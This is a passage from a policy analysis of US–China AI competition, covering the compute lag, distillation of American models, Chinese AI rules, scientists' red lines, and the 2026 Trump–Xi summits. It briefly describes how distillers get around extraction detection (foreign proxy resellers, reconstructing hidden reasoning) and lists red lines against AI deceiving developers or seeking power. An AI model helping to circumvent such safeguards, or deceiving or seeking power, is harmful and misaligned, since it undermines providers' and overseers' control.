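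Others reply that American laboratories use the same methods and can test more of them. ChinaTalk, citing Anson Ho of Epoch AI, sees little reason to expect companies with less compute to find better methods faster, since those with more can run more experiments. It acknowledges some famous Chinese innovations but says American ones far outnumber them. Astral Codex Ten also doubts that DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2 show a Chinese advantage in efficiency.

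An efficiency method that both sides use can't close the gap between them. If it doubles what each side gets from its chips, a side with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes this point, and adds that knowledge can flow from rich laboratories to poor ones when researchers change jobs, gossip, or rebuild an innovation from public information. Knowledge flows the other way too, and according to *America First*, several techniques that Chinese labs pioneered have become central to American models. DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail and the leading American companies mostly don't, so any advantage that stays secret is more likely to be American.

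V3 suggests that chip scarcity leads to kinds of efficiency that wouldn't give a Chinese company an edge under a compute ceiling. Its engineers put much of their effort into working around slow interconnects, a problem that American companies with H100s didn't have, and into 8-bit arithmetic, which saves chip time without saving any FLOP. Mixture-of-experts would help under a ceiling, but anyone can use it.

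Followers might skip experiments that the leader has already done and put more of their chips into the final training run. Epoch AI tested this by comparing the compute in MiniMax's and Z.ai's final training runs with each company's total spending on research and development. MiniMax put a relatively large share into training, as the theory predicts, but Z.ai did not. Epoch considers the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies.

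A ceiling would make this dispute matter more. If everyone trained at the same scale, better methods and data would be the main ways left to get ahead, and American companies could still run more experiments to find them.

### How many months behind China is

Most estimates put China's best models about half a year behind America's. Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14. *DeepSeek-V4* puts V4-Pro three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning. CFR reports that a joint assessment by the American and British governments puts K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Other estimates are smaller. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggests that, after K3's release, the gap is three to five months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap has shrunk from 12–14 months to 2–3, and treats this as evidence that withholding compute doesn't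 preserve the American lead.

These figures usually measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls this the backward-looking gap and distinguishes it from the forward-looking gap, the time China will need to reach today's American level. The two are equal only if China advances from here as fast as the United States did. A compute ceiling would make them differ, because Chinese companies would have to make the same progress without larger training runs.

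Measuring by release date adds another error, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's writer would add about two months to the American lead to correct for this. The estimates also jump with each new release, so a figure from the week after K3 came out will look better for China than one from the week before.

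### How much of the progress is borrowed

A seven-month lag is surprisingly small for companies with so few chips. The usual explanation is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. 80,000 Hours reports that, according to Anthropic, Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

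The Institute for Progress has tried to measure the effect, using a method ChinaTalk explains. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, the institute's 16-to-1 ratio between the leading laboratories should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates from the available evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1, that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings of compute, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months, and distillation helps China as much as two doublings, or four times as many chips.

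The rule also provides a check on how fast methods improve. A doubling every 3.25 months is about a 13-fold increase a year. The compute in notable training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so better methods and everything else account for the remaining factor of a little over three. That is close to the figure Scher and colleagues cite.

ChinaTalk used this work to estimate that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the American lead. It prefers the term "drafting", which in cycling means saving energy by riding behind someone else, because distillation is only one way Chinese companies benefit from the leader. They can also wait a few months and buy the same training data or practice tasks for their models at a much lower price. They can copy methods that American companies have already proved, hear about promising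 research, or steal secrets.

The weakest part of the estimate is its starting ratio. The last column below shows how many months distillation and other help would have to account for if China's real lag is 6.5 months and each doubling of compute corresponds to 3.25 months.

| US-to-China ratio | What it compares | Lead from compute alone (months) | Left to explain (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | whole countries | 8.4 | 1.9 |
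| 16 | leading laboratories | 13 | 6.5 |
| 50 | largest training runs | 18.3 | 11.8 |

Chinese companies seem to need hardly any American help when judged by the national ratio, but a great deal when judged by the ratio between the largest runs. The laboratory ratio is probably the best of the three for this purpose, because companies use their chips for experiments as well as final runs, but it is also the hardest to check from outside. The value of a doubling is uncertain too. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which makes each doubling worth between 3.6 and 7.2 months and leaves more for distillation to explain.

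There is also little direct evidence of how much a company learns from a rival's model. When DeepSeek distilled its own model, R1, it could see all of R1's reasoning, but a Claude customer sees only what Anthropic shows. Any performance that compute doesn't explain could also come from better Chinese methods as easily as from copying.

Several technical writers think people overrate distillation. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that outputs from frontier models give a new model a good start in reasoning but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* considers most distillation fairly benign, with developers using a model to clean up data they already have. It finds that the operations Anthropic described had very mixed effects. Interconnects' article on K3 credits Moonshot with careful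 work on data, algorithms and architecture.

American companies have strong reasons to emphasise copying. Anthropic claims that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing the gaps in the chip controls. The lower end of that range is close to ChinaTalk's figure, but Anthropic sells the models that the Chinese companies are copying and wants Congress to make large-scale distillation illegal.

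Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect extraction, which creates a natural test of how much distillation helps China. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90 to 99% less data. If distillation matters as much as the Institute for Progress thinks, China's lag should grow noticeably over the next year or so. But the test will be imperfect, because distillation is still possible. Resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their users' prompts and outputs as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Customers can also still see which files a model edits and which tests it runs when coding, the field where ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies have borrowed most.

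### What happens to the follower when the leader stops

If American companies stopped training larger models, Chinese companies would have no newer ones to learn from. ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States could slow down by itself. If it restricted its companies' compute, its lead would shrink less than people expect, since by the institute's rule halving their compute would shorten the lead by only about three months. If companies kept building but held each model back for another six months, China would lose about six months of new models to copy, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States might not need an agreement with China to regulate. If the US government came to believe this, it would have less reason to offer China chips in exchange for signing one.

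A ceiling would also limit Chinese companies. If the two countries agreed on 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of China's largest run, Chinese companies could catch up with the best existing American models only through better methods. A seven-month lag equals a little more than two doublings of compute, so those methods would have to provide the equivalent of about 4.5 times as much compute. At a threefold gain a year, catching up would take about 16 months instead of seven, and longer if Chinese methods improved more slowly without new American models to study.

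During that time, American companies could use the large models they trained before the agreement to teach smaller, legal ones. The country with better teacher models would therefore keep an advantage for some time, whereas in the worked example both countries had equal standing from the day they signed. Chinese companies could reduce the American advantage if they still had access to the same models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers keep what they gain from each generation of American models they distil, so they would at least not fall back if that access ended.

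A treaty would therefore need a rule for distillation. If it counted the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, a small model distilled from a 10^27 FLOP one would exceed every proposed ceiling, and inspectors would have to trace the source of each company's training data. If it counted only the student's own run, the owner of a large model could train a smaller one with much of the same ability without coming near the limit. China would want the looser rule for as long as it could distill American models, and the stricter one if it lost access to them.

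Some Chinese executives already see following other companies as a strategic problem. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. *The Information* reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, but the Chinese outlet LatePost, as relayed by AI Under Heaven, reported another reason: copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that without more original work "China will forever be a follower". The chip controls work against this ambition, because scarcity seems to have produced imitation as well as efficiency. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that shortages of chips and good data had led some laboratories to distil from Claude just to be fast.

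If the Institute for Progress is roughly right, access to American models helps Chinese companies as much as quadrupling their chips would. Relief from export controls that only doubled their chips would not make up for losing that access. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to ask for both, and Scher and Thiergart have already imagined a deal in which the United States offers its previous generation of models. If the doubters are right, access is worth much less, and chips remain the better inducement.

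## What China has said and agreed to so far

Chinese negotiators could ask for chips, access to American models or a threshold that suits them, but no Chinese official is known to have proposed an international limit on training compute. The public record consists of domestic rules, diplomatic texts, statements by Chinese scientists and the results of three meetings between the US and Chinese presidents in 2026. Most of it concerns the risks of AI in general, though it gives some idea of how well a threshold would fit Chinese practice and how far the two governments have got.

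### What triggers duties in China's own rules

China's main binding rule for chatbots is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The measures apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, and exempt research that never reaches the public. Companies must keep prohibited content out of the model's answers. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, they also need a security assessment and must file their algorithm with the regulator. A company could therefore train a model with 10^27 FLOP for its own use without any duty under the measures, but would need an assessment to offer the public a small chatbot that talks about politics.

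A training threshold applies before anyone knows what the finished model can do or who will use it, so China would need a new kind of rule to implement one. Its regulators have at least considered the idea. In September 2024, the national committee for cybersecurity standards published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of nonbinding recommendations. One is to register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold, but the committee gave no figure. In its 2025 revision, the committee graded risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, but not by training compute.

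Chinese legal scholars have also included compute in a proposed AI law. In 2024, Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and her colleagues proposed extra duties for "critical AI". The category includes foundation models (large general models that others build on) above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use, though the draft again sets no figure. A rival academic draft, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require a permit for any AI on a government "negative list".

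The only FLOP figure Chinese ministries have published is the 10^26 in the draft export list of October 2026. If regulators used that figure for domestic registration, no Chinese model released by that October would have to register. A developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and tripled its training compute each year would reach 10^26 in about a year and a half.

| Text | Status | What triggers duties | Role of training compute |
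|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | binding | offering a service to the public, with more duties if it could sway opinion | none |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024) | recommendation | level of risk and type of use | registration above an unstated threshold |
| Revised framework (2025) | recommendation | type of use, intelligence, scale of use | not a grading criterion |
| Draft law by Zhang and colleagues (2024) | academic proposal | "critical AI" | one possible criterion, no figure |
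| Draft law from the Academy of Social Sciences | academic proposal | place on a negative list | none stated |
| Draft export list (2026) | government draft | exporting listed technology | 10^26 FLOP, or other conditions |

Where compute appears in these texts, it triggers registration, extra duties or a licence. None of them sets a ceiling, so a licensing trigger would depart less from Chinese practice than a ceiling would. This somewhat supports the high-threshold case, but a treaty addresses what another country's companies might train, and domestic regulators have never had to deal with that problem.

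### What China proposes to other governments

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and China (2025) submitted it again to a UN commission on science and technology in November 2025. Under the initiative, governments would give equal weight to development and security. It supports testing AI systems based on their level of risk and keeping them under human control. It also opposes using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to obstruct other countries' AI development, which is how Beijing describes the chip controls. The initiative does not make its call for safety conditional on ending the controls, or the reverse.

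In its diplomacy, China mainly treats computing power as something countries need more of. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as a possible "international public good". The plan encourages countries to build data centres and the power supply for them, and to help poorer countries do so. It also recommends risk assessments and rules that vary with the level of risk. A low compute threshold would be hard to reconcile with spreading computing power, but a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would hardly affect that goal, since few developing countries will train models that large soon.

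Xi returned to the same themes in Shanghai in July 2026. He warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and said that its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he also asked for greater awareness of the risks and opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI. He did not name the United States, but the remark about national security was probably a criticism of its chip controls, which American officials justify on those grounds.

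The day before that speech, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. Five more states, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The organisation's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. RCC lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Xinhua's summary of the agreement mentions no limit on training.

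According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect, and a member can withdraw on a year's notice. That is three times the notice Finke recommends for an agreement that limits frontier AI, but members of the Shanghai organisation have much less to gain by leaving suddenly. A body that sets technical standards could one day settle how to count training compute, for instance whether to include post-training. But without the United States, it could not limit American training runs, which is what China wants if the low-ceiling case is right.

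### Chinese scientists on thresholds and red lines

Prominent Chinese scientists have supported training thresholds more openly than any official. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings about catastrophic risks. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, signed the resulting statement with Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, and Western scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They asked governments to immediately start registering models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds."

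The same statement proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its developers. The red lines cover what a system does, and governments would learn from registration which developers might be close to crossing them. The scientists gave no FLOP figure and didn't ask for a compute ceiling.

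Later that year, some of them went further. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, 2024) argued that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. In October 2025, Yao and Zhang also signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A government would need some way to enforce such a ban, and a low ceiling on training compute is one of the few that anyone has drafted. The signatories' reason was safety, and in the worked example only a safety motive gave China a reason to want a ceiling below the size of its own largest training run.

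These scientists signed as individuals, though some have official connections. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, for example, signed the Beijing statement and has chaired a national expert committee on AI governance. The Chinese government watches political speech closely and has tolerated the statements, which suggests that it doesn't regard a threshold as a hostile idea. But letting professors discuss a limit doesn't commit the government to one, and it can disown them if the discussion becomes inconvenient.

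Policy scholars have said more about how to negotiate than about where to set a limit. In May 2026, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told AFP that discussing chip exports in separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere" for talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Separate meetings would make it harder to trade chip exports for a training limit, at least at first. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai said that both governments still see practical value in talking, although the rivalry over chips and computing power has not eased.

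An unofficial dialogue in October 2025 also separated AI risk from export controls. In the consensus document published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), American and Chinese participants agreed that AI poses systemic risks that no country can address alone. They mentioned the American Entity List in a separate point, alongside tariffs, rare earths and market access. So even people who favoured cooperation on both subjects treated export restrictions as a matter for trade negotiators.

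### Results of the 2026 summits

The two governments had talked about AI risk once before, in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) called that discussion "candid and constructive". China's Foreign Ministry also used friendly language, but added that its side had stated a stern position on American restrictions and suppression in AI. The ministry's account confirms that the controls came up, but not the later American claim that Beijing made their removal a condition for progress.

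That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina traces this agreement to the Geneva dialogue and says the two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk for two years.

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun of China's Foreign Ministry, who confirmed the dialogue and said the two countries should promote the development of AI and improve its governance. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific purpose, a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That goal needs rules on security and access to models, but not a limit on how large a model American and Chinese companies may train.

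At the September summit in Washington, the two governments made their dialogue regular. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said they would exchange views on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with another exchange by November. They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. American officials had proposed an alert system before the summit for incidents that threaten national security, but the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. Such a channel would let one government warn the other about a runaway AI agent without revealing how much compute anyone had used to train it.

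The results of the November meeting in Shenzhen are harder to establish because the two governments' accounts of them differ. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and for AI that "always remains under human control". According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's Foreign Ministry also said that Trump called for cooperation, but it described no specific safety mechanism.

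Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent said in a television interview that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found that no written statement from the talks included this.

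Bessent's own descriptions of the understanding also differ. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers first to "any military decisions" and later to launching a "major military operation". The first version could cover an AI system that chooses targets for a single drone, while the second might not. His claim that Xi agreed to human involvement is plausible, because it extends the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons and fits Xi's language about human control. But it is one side's account, and the scope of the understanding is unclear.

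| Meeting in 2026 | Reported result | Who has stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | government talks on AI | China's Foreign Ministry and Bessent |
| Washington, September | regular dialogue on risks and benefits | White House, in writing |
| Washington, September | channel for AI incidents | both governments |
| Shenzhen, November | Xi's call for coordination on safety and human control | Chinese account |
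| Shenzhen, November | "joint guardrails" | Trump, to reporters |
| Shenzhen, November | humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments jointly confirmed the incident channel, so that result is firmer than the unwritten ones from November. None of the six results limits how either country trains its models.

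The summits count against the broadest version of the refusal case, since Xi asked for coordination on AI safety three days after the United States restricted remote access to chips. But they give little support to the idea of trading chips for limits, and the two governments have no obvious forum for negotiating that trade. Their new Board of Trade seems to cover "non-sensitive" goods and leave out advanced chips and AI, according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

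### Trump's rejection of global regulation

On the day Xi asked for coordination on safety, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He added that the technology had "some bad elements" and needed careful management. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that before the September summit he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and had called warnings of catastrophe a "hoax".

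His officials agree with him about international bodies. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, welcomed dialogue with China in September but said it must not "drift toward global governance". He also rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control", and the US has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI, according to Stan. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which includes a governing council and foreign inspectors, is close to what Kratsios says his government will not accept.

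Trump's "joint guardrails" make his position less clear. He may object to rules made by many countries but be open to a deal between two leaders. A bilateral training threshold could avoid that objection, but one low enough to bind American companies would still "control or stifle" their work. Bessent said after the November summit that American laboratories must keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Capping training runs at the size of China's largest would remove much of that lead, so the Trump administration might well refuse a threshold before China had to respond to one.

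Some American politicians take the opposite view, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports. If the Chinese government expected a later administration to share her view, it might prepare for negotiations that Trump would never open. It would also have to consider that that administration's successor could reverse the position again, as American presidents have done with the chip controls.

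For now, Trump's refusal lets Xi ask for safety coordination without much risk that Washington will respond with a specific limit. He can present China to developing countries as the responsible power while Chinese companies keep training larger models. His concern may still be sincere, since a leader worried about losing control of AI would probably say the same things.

### What public statements can reveal

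How much a statement reveals about China's intentions depends on how likely Beijing would be to make it anyway. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that China would accept a verified threshold. Let *a* be the probability that a government willing to accept one would make a given statement, and *b* the probability that an unwilling government would make it. After hearing the statement, the observer should put the chance of acceptance at

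(0.3 × *a*) ÷ (0.3 × *a* + 0.7 × *b*)

Calls for human control are popular and require little of a government, so both willing and unwilling governments would make them. To use invented numbers, if a willing government had a 90% chance of making such a call (*a*) and an unwilling one 70% (*b*), the estimated chance of acceptance would rise only to about 36%. Compulsory registration of large training runs at home would be stronger evidence, because it would burden Chinese companies and create the administrative system that a treaty needs. If a willing government had a 40% chance of introducing it and an unwilling one 10%, the same starting estimate would rise to about 63%. An unwilling government might also want registration for its own reasons, such as keeping control of its companies, and the more likely that is, the weaker registration would be as evidence that China would accept a treaty.

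Accounts of private talks have a different weakness, because the people who give them usually favour a particular policy. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, said that in earlier talks American experts focused on safety while the Chinese focused on export controls. He concludes that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety", according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). He was in a position to know what the Chinese said, and the Foreign Ministry's own account of Geneva also includes the complaints about restrictions. But a government hoping to trade a training limit for chips would also have talked about chips first.

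China's silence about thresholds is just as hard to interpret, because the United States has not proposed one and Beijing would gain little by naming a number first. A low number could reveal weak chip production, and a high one could look like a refusal to take the risks seriously. A confidential American proposal with a specific threshold, inspection rules and terms for chip sales would force Chinese officials to take a position, which they can now avoid. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, but no report of the planned agenda mentioned such a proposal.
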